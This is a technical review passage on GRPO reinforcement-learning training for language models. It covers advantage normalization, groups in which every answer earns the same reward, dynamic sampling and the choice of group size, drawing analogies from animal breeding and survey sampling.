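Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared per-group scaling, batch-wide scaling and no scaling in an 8-billion-parameter model. They used mathematics problems with checkable answers, 48 prompts per step and groups of 16. For each run, they fitted a curve relating the success rate on held-out problems to the compute C spent on training:

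gain in success rate = (ceiling − starting rate) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The curve helps separate the two effects of the division. A better step size should lower C_mid or raise B, so the model reaches the same ceiling sooner. Giving the wrong prompts too much weight could lower the ceiling, if the model cannot learn to solve them all. Khatri and colleagues found that the three methods performed similarly and chose batch-wide scaling because it was slightly better. They list normalization among the choices that mainly affect efficiency and hardly change the ceiling. By contrast, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

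*Magistral* (2025) likewise found no significant difference in evaluation scores or growth in answer length between per-group scaling, minibatch scaling and no scaling. The Magistral team chose minibatch scaling for its experiments because earlier work had shown that per-group scaling gives extra weight to easy and hard questions.

These results agree with the similarity calculation, which gives at least 0.938 for groups of 16. They don't test the breeders' prediction, because none of the comparisons varied the group size.

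The large runs also provide little evidence about graded rewards, where the division can do much more harm, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's forecasting experiments. These studies divided by the group's own standard deviation, by a batch-wide one, or not at all. None tried shrinkage, a compromise that depends on group size.

### The division as an adaptive step size

The argument for the division is that it speeds up training. According to *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, the variance of the rewards within a prompt estimates the local curvature of the objective, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. An optimizer can safely take longer steps where the curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation gives longer steps to prompts with low reward variance. The division therefore acts as a step size that adapts to each prompt.

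A model with a single parameter θ for each prompt illustrates this. Let the success rate be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The gradient of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 0.5 and 0.0475 at 0.05. Without the division, the harder prompt's parameter therefore moves 5.3 times more slowly than the easier one's. With the division, in a large group, the speeds are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so its parameter moves only 2.3 times more slowly. Dividing by the variance instead would make both parameters move equally fast.

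*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* proves that the division speeds up convergence under an orthogonality assumption and confirms the effect on synthetic tasks and grade-school mathematics. The assumption matters because a longer step on one prompt can undo progress on another when the two share parameters. The extra weight that the division gives hard prompts helps if the model would otherwise neglect them, but hurts if it reduces progress on prompts where the model could have improved more.

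### What matched learning rates would change

Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, using groups of eight and a toy policy that writes no text and has one parameter per prompt, as in the formula above. The quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it, which is a clear example of the speed-up.

The difference depends heavily on the learning rate. In the toy policy, a mixed group increases θ by the learning rate times s with the division, and by the learning rate times s² without it. In groups of eight, s lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so at equal learning rates the division makes each step two to three times as large. Doubling the learning rate without the division would match the steps from evenly split groups but leave those from groups with a single success about a third smaller. Multiplying it by 3.02 would make every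 step at least as large as with the division, which should close the gap between 0.99 and 0.88.

Larger steps also do no harm in this simulation. Every mixed group raises the prompt's success rate, even if its only success was a fluke, so training can never overshoot. In a language model, steps that are too large can destroy what the model has learned.

Most language-model runs also differ in using the Adam optimizer, which divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by the running root mean square of that gradient. Multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes both by the same factor, so the constant cancels. Hou points this out in explaining GRPO's tolerance of noisy rewards, and it also applies to the scale of the advantages. For example, the doubling in groups of two should have almost no effect under Adam. Even the large difference in loss between GRPO and Dr.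 GRPO, which comes from their length divisions, should mostly cancel if it stays constant.

Adam does not fully cancel differences in gradient scale. Its running averages take time to catch up when a batch-wide standard deviation falls during training. Many trainers also cap the length of the gradient before passing it to Adam, and this cap may shorten the steps of one version and not the other. The versions also still weight hard and easy prompts differently. Matching the learning rates would therefore probably shrink the reported differences between language models less than it shrinks the difference in the toy simulation.

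The best learning rate may still differ between versions. In Hou's experiments, standard GRPO reached 52.6% at the chosen learning rate. At about a third of that rate, it reached 45.4% after 80 steps and was still improving. At three times the rate, it peaked at 47.8% after 30 steps and then fell to 37.2%. These losses of 7 and 15 points are larger than the four-point range among Hou's variants, so in a comparison at a single learning rate, a better-tuned run can easily look like a better way of scaling the advantages.

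## Groups in which every answer earns the same reward

Silent groups, whose answers all earn the same reward, do not change the model whichever divisor is used, yet their answers take as much compute to generate as any others. Graded rewards rarely tie exactly, though near-ties cause a separate problem. With rewards of 0 and 1, however, silent groups can outnumber the rest.

### How often groups fall silent

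Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p and its answers are independent. All G answers are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so

probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 91% | 66% | 44% |

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate the success rate below which every answer earns the same reward in most groups. It is 15.9% for groups of four, 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32. Doubling the group size only about halves this threshold, so larger groups help little with prompts that the model almost never solves.

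The silent rate, however, exaggerates what small groups lose. Suppose we sample 16 answers to a prompt with a success rate of 0.05. If we split them into eight pairs, an average of 0.76 pairs are mixed and the rest are silent. A single group of 16 is silent only 44% of the time. Yet with leave-one-out advantages the expected update is the same in both cases, because the correct answer in the rare mixed pair gets the full weight of +1. The update from pairs is noisier.

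### All-or-none traits and plateaus

Breeders meet the same difficulty with traits that an animal either shows or does not, such as surviving an infection. Dempster and Lerner analysed these traits in 1950. They assumed that each animal has a normally distributed liability, which nobody can observe, and shows the trait if its liability exceeds a threshold. If p is the fraction of animals that show the trait and z is the height of the standard normal curve at the threshold, then

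heritability of the visible trait = heritability of the liability × z² / (p(1 − p))

The last factor is 0.64 when half the animals show the trait, 0.22 when 5% or 95% do, and 0.07 when 1% or 99% do. If nearly every animal survives, survival is hardly evidence of unusual resistance. If nearly every animal dies, the few survivors are exceptional, and a breeder with a large herd can breed from them alone, but a family of eight will usually contain no survivor. GRPO's small groups have the same problem when correct answers are rare. A lone correct answer gets a large advantage, but most groups don't contain one. Right-or-wrong grading also doesn't show how close a wrong answer was to being right, just as a record of deaths doesn't show how close each animal came to surviving.

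A breeder can adjust the dose of the infection until about half the animals survive, or measure something else, such as the number of parasites in each animal. Researchers have tried both approaches with GRPO, either by looking for prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds or by adding another measurement.

In evolutionary search, a region where all candidates have equal fitness is called a plateau. Selection provides no direction there, but mutation continues, and the population may wander to an edge. A group in which every answer earns the same reward produces no such wandering, so the model can escape only through updates from other prompts, which change the parameters that all prompts share. Often the plateau appears only because the group is small. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 has a gradient the model could follow, but about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no successful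 answer and so don't reveal it.

### Rates in real data and training runs

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems, using the number of times the language model Llama-3.1-8B had solved each problem in 64 attempts.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts gave 59%, 43% and 30% for the three smallest sizes, close to the formula's values. Bay and Yearick also conclude that 11.2% of the problems would give every answer the same reward at any group size, because the model solved them either never or all 64 times. This is too pessimistic, because a problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, but a large enough group would eventually include a success.

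Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, counted silent groups during a GRPO training run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight. Of 16,882 recorded training steps, 58.8% produced silent groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run, which they take as a sign that further training does not get rid of silent groups. The rise may equally be a sign of success, because prompts the model has mastered produce all-correct groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the silent share climbed towards 100% for this reason.

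Other published figures come from putting an average success rate into the formula. Hou found that OLMo-2 1B solved only 0.08% of grade-school problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, every answer would earn the same reward in 99.4% of groups of eight, and a run of 200 steps with 32 groups each would produce about 40 groups with mixed rewards. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, which lowers the predicted share of groups with identical rewards to 20%.

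In the logs from training with the three-example prompt, silent groups are more common than the formula p^G + (1 − p)^G predicts from the average success rate. In the first batches of two runs, 28% and 56% of the answers were in silent groups. In the last batches the figures were 44% and 34%, although the model by then solved about half the problems, for which the formula gives 1%. These are single batches of 32 groups, but the formula is expected to underestimate when prompts differ in difficulty. Its curve bends upward, so its value at the average success rate is always lower than its average over the prompts. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0.01 and half 0.99, the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.8% for groups of eight, while 92% of those groups would be silent.

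Hou also trained two runs with the bare question as the prompt, starting from a success rate of 0.23%. At that rate, with 256 answers per step, more than half of the first steps would contain no correct answer. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. When mixed groups are this rare, the outcome can depend on which few problems the model happens to solve first.

### A run with an estimated 85% of groups silent

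Aphale and Liu fine-tuned the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions for 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, then trained each version with GRPO for 400 steps in groups of eight. The version with the most fine-tuning started with the highest success rate, 18.7% against 15.1% for the version with the least, but did worst afterwards. Its chance of solving a test problem at least once in ten tries peaked at 48%, compared with 81% for the version with the least fine-tuning.

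In one run of the heavily fine-tuned version, the success rate on 40 test problems had fallen to 2.0% by step 200. At that rate, the formula gives 85% silent groups. This estimate is based on test problems rather than a count of groups in training, but another measurement supports it. The model had a 17.6% chance of solving a test problem at least once in ten tries, so at least 82% of groups of eight on these problems would contain only wrong answers.

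Aphale and Liu propose that too much fine-tuning makes the model's answers nearly identical, so every answer in a group earns the same reward. Such groups produce no update, which in their account leaves the model unable to recover. A lack of updates can explain why a model stops learning, but it is a poor explanation for why the success rate fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. Aphale and Liu suggest that the optimizer's leftover momentum and its weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, caused the drop. The model was also not completely stuck, since by step 400 its chance of solving a problem in ten tries had risen again to 33.1%.

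They compare this with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which had success rates of 35% to 41% before GRPO. By the formula, at most 3.2% of groups would be silent at those rates. All four versions of this model improved slightly, which fits the theory, but the two models also differ in size and origin.

### Mixed groups misrepresent the prompt

A group of eight that is not silent must contain at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125 even if the model's success rate on the prompt is 0.05. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* works out the size of this distortion. The expected mean over all groups is p. All-correct groups contribute p^G to it and all-wrong groups contribute nothing. Removing both and dividing by the share of groups that remain gives

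expected mean of a mixed group = (p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

According to the paper's theorem, if an answer is correct with probability p, the expected mean reward of a mixed group (one with both correct and incorrect answers) is above p when p is less than one half, equal to p at one half, and below p when p is greater. Mixed groups therefore make hard prompts look easier than they are and easy prompts look harder. The effect is largest for pairs, because the mean of a mixed pair is always 0.5.

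The table shows mean-centred advantages in mixed groups for a success rate of 0.05. If GRPO subtracted the true success rate instead of the group mean, a correct answer would get +0.95 and a wrong one −0.05.

| Group size | Average group mean | Average advantage if correct | Average advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 4 | 0.270 | +0.713 | −0.263 |
| 8 | 0.149 | +0.831 | −0.145 |
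| 16 | 0.089 | +0.891 | −0.087 |

For a prompt with a success rate of 0.95, the numbers are the same, but with right and wrong exchanged and the signs reversed. The table shows that correct answers to hard prompts get less credit than intended. The error is proportionally larger for wrong answers to the hard prompt, which get nearly three times the intended penalty in groups of eight.

The mean-centred update is still unbiased as a whole. At a success rate of 0.05, 66% of groups of eight are silent, with a mean of about zero, and the other 34% are mixed, with an average mean of 0.149. Together they average 0.05. The mixed groups exaggerate the update for this prompt, and the zeros from the silent groups bring the average back to the right size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* acknowledges that the bias disappears when silent groups count. The bias matters only if the trainer removes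 the silent groups in a way that leaves the exaggeration uncorrected.

The paper's experiment does not really test the theorem, because the theorem holds the prompt fixed and averages over its mixed groups, whereas the experiment holds the group's result fixed and looks at which prompts produced it. The researchers picked 50 prompts from each of two mathematics collections that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly exactly once in eight tries, and compared that success rate with the rate over 128 tries. On 24 prompts from one collection and 15 from the other, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers were correct, so the group mean of 1/8 had probably been too high. On the other 61 prompts it had not. Many prompts of moderate difficulty occasionally give one success in eight, which can easily account for those 61. Of 100 prompts with exactly one wrong answer in eight, 33 showed the corresponding error,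 a group mean that was too low.

To counter the bias, the paper introduces history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It compares each group's mean reward with a running average of the model's success rate. On prompts that look harder than average, it enlarges the advantages of correct answers and shrinks those of wrong ones, and it does the opposite on prompts that look easier. In five runs with Qwen3-4B and groups of eight, HA-DW improved GRPO's scores on five mathematics tests by 1.4 to 3.2 points. When both methods generated the same number of tokens, the average score was 48.0 with HA-DW and 46.5 without it.

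The improvement looks real, but it may not come from removing a bias. HA-DW also multiplies all advantages by a constant. The average score was 47.4 with the constant set to 1 and 48.7 with it set to 1.3. More than half of the gain therefore appeared only with the larger constant, which is the same for hard and easy prompts. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are zero, and they stay zero when HA-DW multiplies them.

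### Finding more mixed groups

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, generates more groups than it needs, discards the silent ones and continues until the batch is full of mixed groups. This is called dynamic sampling. It adds information about correctness, because every group in the batch compares right answers with wrong ones. The expected number of answers it has to generate for each mixed group is

G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

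Getting one group of eight whose answers don't all earn the same reward takes 14 answers on average at a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9, and 24 at 0.05 or 0.95. If all the answers earn the same reward in 44% of groups, as in Big-Math, filling a batch with only the remaining groups would take 1.8 times as many answers as the batch contains.

In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling needed the fewest steps to learn the hardest quarter of the prompts, but it generated 3.5 times as many answers, which a comparison by steps leaves out. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* reports that DAPO's average mathematics scores were 0.3, 1.1 and 0.8 points higher than GRPO's on three models. The DAPO runs also used a different clipping range and made nine passes through the training data instead of three, so they do not isolate the effect of dynamic sampling.

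The way a trainer replaces groups with identical rewards affects how much each prompt counts. If it replaces them with groups from new prompts, the relative weights stay the same on average. Groups with mixed rewards exaggerate the updates for hard prompts, but hard prompts also drop out of the batch more often. If the trainer instead resamples the same prompt until the rewards differ, hard prompts no longer drop out, so the exaggeration remains. With standardized advantages and groups of eight, a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 normally has a multiplier 25% as large as that of a prompt with a success rate of 0.5. Resampling the same prompt raises this to 75%, which strengthens the difficulty bias that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove.

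Grading errors are another hazard of dynamic sampling, which keeps only groups whose answers earn different rewards. If the model never solves a prompt, the only such groups are those in which the checker wrongly accepted some of the answers.

Dynamic sampling has to generate a group before it can detect that every answer earns the same reward. GRESO tries to avoid generating such groups. According to Yu and colleagues, it uses the rewards from each prompt's earlier answers in training to predict which prompts will be uninformative, and skips them. Like dynamic sampling, it concentrates training on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. But a few groups with identical rewards are weak evidence that a prompt will remain uninformative. A prompt with a success rate of 0.05 produces two such groups of eight in a row 44% of the time, even though a third of its groups are mixed. Any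 such rule has to retry skipped prompts occasionally, especially as the model improves.

Trainers can also filter the prompts once, before training starts. Aphale and Liu kept only problems that a partly fine-tuned version of their model had solved between one and 14 times in 16 tries. Their most heavily fine-tuned version still collapsed. A filter can go out of date during training, because a prompt that produces mixed rewards with one version of a model may produce the same reward for every answer with another.

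Making the task easier, as Hou's three examples did, is another way to get mixed groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) proposes rewriting very hard problems so that the model reasons backwards, which makes at least one success more likely.

In the same paper, the researchers divided training problems by how often the untrained model solved them in eight tries, then trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on each part. Medium problems helped most and hard ones least, and training on easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full dataset. When the researchers trained on single problems, some hard ones improved test scores, but many lowered them sharply, sometimes below the level before training. In one harmful case, the rewarded answer to a geometry problem consisted only of the number 40. GRPO gives the only correct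 answer in a group the same large advantage whether the model reasoned correctly or guessed, so finding more mixed groups on very hard prompts can also reinforce more lucky guesses.

### Getting a signal out of silent groups

A silent group does contain some information about correctness, which GRPO loses by subtracting the group mean. Averaged over the model's correct answers, the parameter direction that makes an answer more likely is

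gradient of p / p

Averaged over its wrong answers, it is

−(gradient of p) / (1 − p)

Making wrong answers less likely raises the success rate, p, but each wrong answer carries only p/(1 − p) times as strong a signal as a correct one. When p is 0.05, that is one nineteenth. If the model never solves the prompt, the signal is zero, and penalizing all the answers only adds noise. All-correct groups have a similar problem, since a correct answer carries little signal when nearly all answers are correct. Bay and Yearick mention methods that recover this signal by comparing each reward with a constant instead of the group mean.

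RL-ZVP, named for the "zero-variance prompts" it tries to use, rewards all-correct groups and penalizes all-wrong ones. It uses each token's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, to set the size of that token's advantage. High entropy shows that the model was undecided at a token, not that it made a mistake there. The grader gives every answer in an all-wrong group the same score, so any differences in how RL-ZVP treats those answers reflect the model's uncertainty.

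Yu and colleagues' own method, EP-GRPO, uses a different internal signal. When every answer in a group earns the same reward, it computes token-level advantages from how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and takes their sign from the shared reward. Both methods work without extra answers, but they can't identify which of eight failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

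An outside measurement can. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, trained robot-control models, for which each attempt is expensive. They rewarded each attempt with

reward = success + λ × quality

where success is 0 or 1, quality lies between 0 and 1, and λ was 0.2 in the main experiments. Quality was based on the largest force the robot applied to any object other than the one it was supposed to handle, so clumsy attempts scored lower. Since λ is less than 1, every success still earns more than every failure.

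Prism-GRPO uses leave-one-out advantages because dividing by the standard deviation would cancel λ and make careful failure count almost as much as success. Suppose four failed attempts have quality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so their rewards are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The best attempt gets a leave-one-out advantage of +0.08, compared with +1 for a lone success under right-or-wrong rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation would give it +1.34, close to the +1.73 that GRPO gives a lone success in a group of four.

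The tests covered four simulated tasks, such as lifting a pot, with groups of eight and five runs per setting. The method reached target success rates with up to 56% fewer attempts than GRPO with dynamic sampling and a right-or-wrong reward. It also made the robots' movements cleaner, and the improvement carried over to a real robot. Quality scores based on smoothness or on a vision-language model's judgment also helped.

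Breeders call this indirect selection, which means choosing animals on one trait to improve another. It works to the extent that the two traits share causes. Deng and colleagues prove that adding the quality reward still increases success, to a first approximation, provided that the directions that improve quality and success do not conflict. They assume this condition rather than measuring it directly, and report the correlation between quality and success across all starting scenes. Part of that correlation can arise because robots both succeed more often and move more cleanly in easy scenes. Selection within a group depends only on the correlation among attempts at the same scene, so pooling scenes is a mistake, just as it would be for a maize breeder to pool plants grown in good and bad soil.

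The full benefit required adding the quality score to mixed groups as well as silent ones, so making silent groups usable cannot explain all of it. The part that comes from silent groups should shrink as groups grow, because larger groups are silent less often. If quality scores never tie, every group is usable under the combined reward. For that case, the table shows how many times more attempts dynamic sampling needs per usable group with the right-or-wrong reward than with the combined reward.

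| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 12.9 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

At a success rate of 0.1, the combined reward saves almost no attempts in groups of 32. At 0.02, it halves the number of attempts needed per usable group, but more than half of those groups contain only failures, so their updates can teach the robot to fail more gently without teaching it to succeed.

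## Few large groups or many small ones

A trainer with a fixed budget of answers has to decide how to divide it:

total answers = group size × prompts per update × number of updates

For example, a trainer who generates 150,000 answers can make 293 updates, each using either 256 prompts with two answers per prompt or 32 prompts with 16. If the training set contains 7,500 prompts, the trainer goes through it ten times with the first plan and 1.25 times with the second.

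Breeders have a formula for a similar choice between a few large groups and many small ones. For GRPO, sampling theory predicts that a broad range of group sizes will work almost equally well. Published results still conflict, mostly because the comparisons change the total number of answers or the number of updates along with the group size.

### How many animals to raise per generation

Suppose a breeder can raise C animals in total, spread over as many generations as the breeder likes. Large generations use up the budget quickly. Small ones allow many rounds of selection, but each round descends from only a few parents, so the herd loses genetic variation by chance. With M parents per generation, the genetic variance shrinks by a fraction 1/M each time. The gain per generation is proportional to the standard deviation, so it shrinks about half as fast. Adding up the gains over T generations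 gives

total gain = 2M × selection intensity × initial standard deviation × (1 − e^(−T/(2M)))

*Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* finds the plan that maximizes this total for a population of constant size:

animals per generation = 1.213 × √C
number of generations = 0.824 × √C
share kept as parents = 27%

With a total of C = 10,000 animals, the breeder should raise 121 per generation, keep 33 of them as parents and continue for 82 generations. With 100 times as many animals, the breeder should raise ten times as many per generation and continue for ten times as many generations. The total gain also grows in proportion to √C, so doubling it requires four times as many animals.

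The figure of 27% is a compromise, because keeping fewer parents raises the selection intensity but uses up variation faster. The best share maximizes the intensity multiplied by the square root of the share kept. This product is 0.64 at 27%, compared with 0.56 for the top half and 0.55 for the top tenth. Choosing the wrong population size reduces the gain more. By the formula, the gain is 31% lower when generations are half the best size and 25% lower when they are twice the best size.

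In simulations of a trait with 10,000 genes, the predictions worked well for small populations. With larger budgets, the best population was larger and the gain smaller than predicted, because selection also used up variation.

### From herds to batches

The part of this result most likely to apply to GRPO is that small budgets suit small populations, and that a larger budget should go toward both larger populations and more generations. But the population corresponds to the whole batch, not to the group, because all the answers in a batch jointly determine the next version of the model, just as all the parents in a generation jointly determine the next generation. The square-root rule therefore applies to how many answers to use per update, and does not help a trainer decide whether 512 answers should come from 256 prompts or from 32.

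The numbers do not apply to GRPO. The derivation assumes that the breeder measures the trait without error and keeps only the best animals, and that mutation adds no new variation. GRPO uses noisy rewards, learns from its worst answers as well as its best, and samples new answers at every step.

Breeding also has no equivalent of the learning rate. A trainer with small batches can take smaller steps and let the noise average out over many updates. If the model barely changes between steps, eight plain gradient steps on 64 answers each have nearly the same effect as one step on 512 answers at eight times the learning rate. A breeder who kept too few parents cannot undo the damage this way, because the lost gene variants cannot be recovered.

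### Splitting one batch into groups

Choosing between more prompts and larger groups resembles a problem in survey sampling. A statistician who can afford 1,000 interviews has to decide how many villages to visit and how many households to interview in each. Households in the same village are similar, so visiting many villages helps, but the statistician needs to interview a few households in each to learn how they differ.

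In GRPO, two kinds of noise affect an update. Different prompts pull the model in different directions, so the update depends on which prompts happen to be in the batch. Call the standard deviation of this pull b. Each answer also adds noise of its own. Call its standard deviation a, measured with a perfect baseline. With Q prompts and leave-one-out advantages, and with the answers' directions unrelated to one another,

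variance of the update = b²/Q + a²/(Q × (G − 1))

The last term contains G − 1 instead of G because the baseline is itself an estimate from the other G − 1 answers. If the batch contains N answers in total, Q is N/G, and the variance becomes

(G/N) × (b² + a²/(G − 1))

This is smallest when

G = 1 + a/b

The table shows how many answers a trainer needs for an equally precise update, relative to the best group size.

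| a/b | Best G | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.60 | 2.58 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 |
| 15 | 16 | 1.77 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Groups of four or eight stay within 20% of the best in every row. This is useful because the ratio a/b probably varies with the task and the stage of training. Somewhat larger groups are better when training makes several passes over a fixed set of prompts, because every prompt is then used and the differences between prompts partly cancel.

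Prompts also don't all need the same number of answers. The update is most precise when G − 1 is proportional to the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, a rule called Neyman allocation. A prompt with a success rate of 0.5 would then get 2.3 times as many answers, beyond the first, as one with a success rate of 0.05. Bay and Yearick's group-size law does the opposite, giving the harder prompt about five times as many answers. They want to bring each prompt's expected update close to its large-group value, whereas Neyman allocation reduces random error in an update that is already correct on average.

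### Pairs against groups of 16

Wu and colleagues tested groups of two, the smallest possible size. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. Each run made ten passes over 7,500 problems, either from MATH or chosen at random from DAPO-Math-17k, with right-or-wrong rewards. On average, models trained with pairs reached 98.1% of the performance of those trained with groups of 16, using 12.5% of the answers and 21% of the training time.

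They tested each model on five sets of mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over the five sets. It also gives the improvement from training with pairs as a share of the improvement from training with groups of 16.

| Model and training data | Before | G = 2 | G = 16 | Gain kept | Hours, G = 2 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
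| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 94% | 2.1 and 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 103% | 2.4 and 9.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 85% | 7.1 and 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 89% | 2.1 and 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 94% | 3.6 and 17.7 |

The figure of 98.1% slightly overstates how well pairs did, because the models could already solve some of the problems before training. Pairs achieved 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, which is still remarkable given that they used an eighth of the answers.

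The largest losses in average accuracy were on AMC 2023, where pairs trained on DAPO-Math scored 4.4 and 4.9 points lower than groups of 16. Wu and colleagues also measured how many problems a model solved at least once in 32 tries. The two group sizes were nearly equal overall, at 57.7% and 57.8%, but individual results differed widely. The DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 after training with pairs and 56.4% after training with groups of 16, a gap of about three problems on a 30-problem test. On the same test, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH did 4.6 points better with pairs. Wu and colleagues report no repeat runs, so neither difference is good evidence about group size.

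They also trained a vision model on geometry problems with diagrams and a language model on programming. They report these results only as curves over time, and conclude that pairs work on these tasks too.

### Why pairs might be enough

Wu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons. One is that the noise in an update depends on the total number of answers in the batch, so a trainer can make up for smaller groups by using more prompts. Their proof treats all the answers as independent draws, so it leaves out the error in the baseline, which favours larger groups, and the differences between prompts, which favour smaller ones. If the effect of differences between prompts is negligible, pairs need 1.9 times as many answers as groups of 16 for the same precision.

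Their other argument is that GRPO learns from a contrast. A right and a wrong answer to the same prompt come from the same model, so the parameter directions that make them more likely probably share some noise, which cancels when GRPO subtracts one from the other. For this to work, the correlation has to be fairly high. If both directions have the same variance V and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is

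2V × (1 − ρ)

This is below V, the variance from the right answer alone, only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Wu and colleagues expect a substantial correlation but do not measure it.

They also address the worry that pairs will miss the rare correct answers to hard problems. Eight visits to a prompt with two answers each are as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit with 16, and more likely if training improves the model between visits. This argument is good when the total number of answers is equal, but in their experiment each problem got only 20 answers over ten passes with pairs, compared with 160 with groups of 16. If the success rate on a problem stays at 1%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 18% with 20 tries and 80% with 160. The approximately equal test results suggest that such problems contributed little to the improvement, or that the models learned to solve them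 by practising on others.

### A learning rate eight times as high

Both versions used 512 answers per update, either two answers to each of 256 prompts or 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. Ten passes over 7,500 problems therefore took 293 updates with pairs and 2,344 with groups of 16. Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate for pairs from one millionth to eight millionths to compensate for having fewer updates.

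They justify this with a rule that the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch size. The rule comes from work on plain stochastic gradient descent, but they trained with Adam. They also measure batch size in prompts when they apply the rule, although they measure it in answers when they argue about noise, and both batches had the same number of answers.

Adam largely cancels the scale of the gradient, so the distance a model can travel in training depends mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. This product is the same for both versions:

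293 × 0.000008 = 2,344 × 0.000001 = 0.0023

The pairs could therefore move the model about as far as the groups of 16 did, with an eighth of the answers. The comparison lacks a run with groups of 16 that also makes only 293 updates at the higher learning rate. If that run did as well as the pairs, the saving would come from the learning rate and not from the group size.

Sampling theory makes this explanation likely. By the formula for the variance of an update, pairs can match the precision of groups of 16 with an eighth of the answers only if a is zero, which means that a second answer to the same prompt adds nothing new. If a is three times b, pairs need 22% fewer answers than groups of 16, and if a is seven times b, they need 46% more. The standard run was probably wasteful, taking too many small steps for what it learned. Raising the learning rate does not always remove such waste, since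 tripling it in Hou's work eventually lowered accuracy.

Taken literally, the breeders' square-root rule comes close to what Wu and colleagues did with pairs. For 150,000 answers, it gives 319 updates of 470 answers each, and they used 293 updates of 512. Given the rule's assumptions, this match is a coincidence. For the 1.2 million answers used with groups of 16, the rule gives 903 updates of 1,329 answers each. The actual run used all the additional answers for more updates, without making each update larger.

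### Replacing silent pairs

A group provides no training signal when all its answers earn the same reward. This happens more often with pairs than with larger groups, and increasingly often as the model improves. Wu and colleagues therefore tried a version that generates a new pair whenever both answers earn the same reward. In a longer run on MATH, this version reached a higher test score than standard GRPO with groups of 16, and took less time.

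They call the compute for the extra answers negligible compared with the savings from pairs, but it can be large. At a success rate of 0.95, finding one mixed pair takes 21 answers on average, of which training uses two. Finding one mixed group of 16 takes 29 answers, of which training uses 16. Pairs therefore save much more on updates than on generating answers. Only the pairs had this replacement mechanism in the experiment, so the results can't show how much of their advantage came from group size.

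### Larger groups with larger budgets

The results in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) seem at first to contradict those with pairs. Tan, Geng and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32, and tested them on 500 held-out problems. For a given number of training problems, groups of 32 gave the highest accuracy. For a given amount of compute, small groups were better when compute was low, and the best group size rose as compute increased.

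The result per training problem is unsurprising, because groups of 32 used eight times as many answers as groups of four. It shows that extra answers help, but not whether they help more in large groups than on additional prompts. The practical choice depends on whether good problems or compute is scarce. A trainer with few good problems and plenty of compute should use large groups or go through the problems more often.

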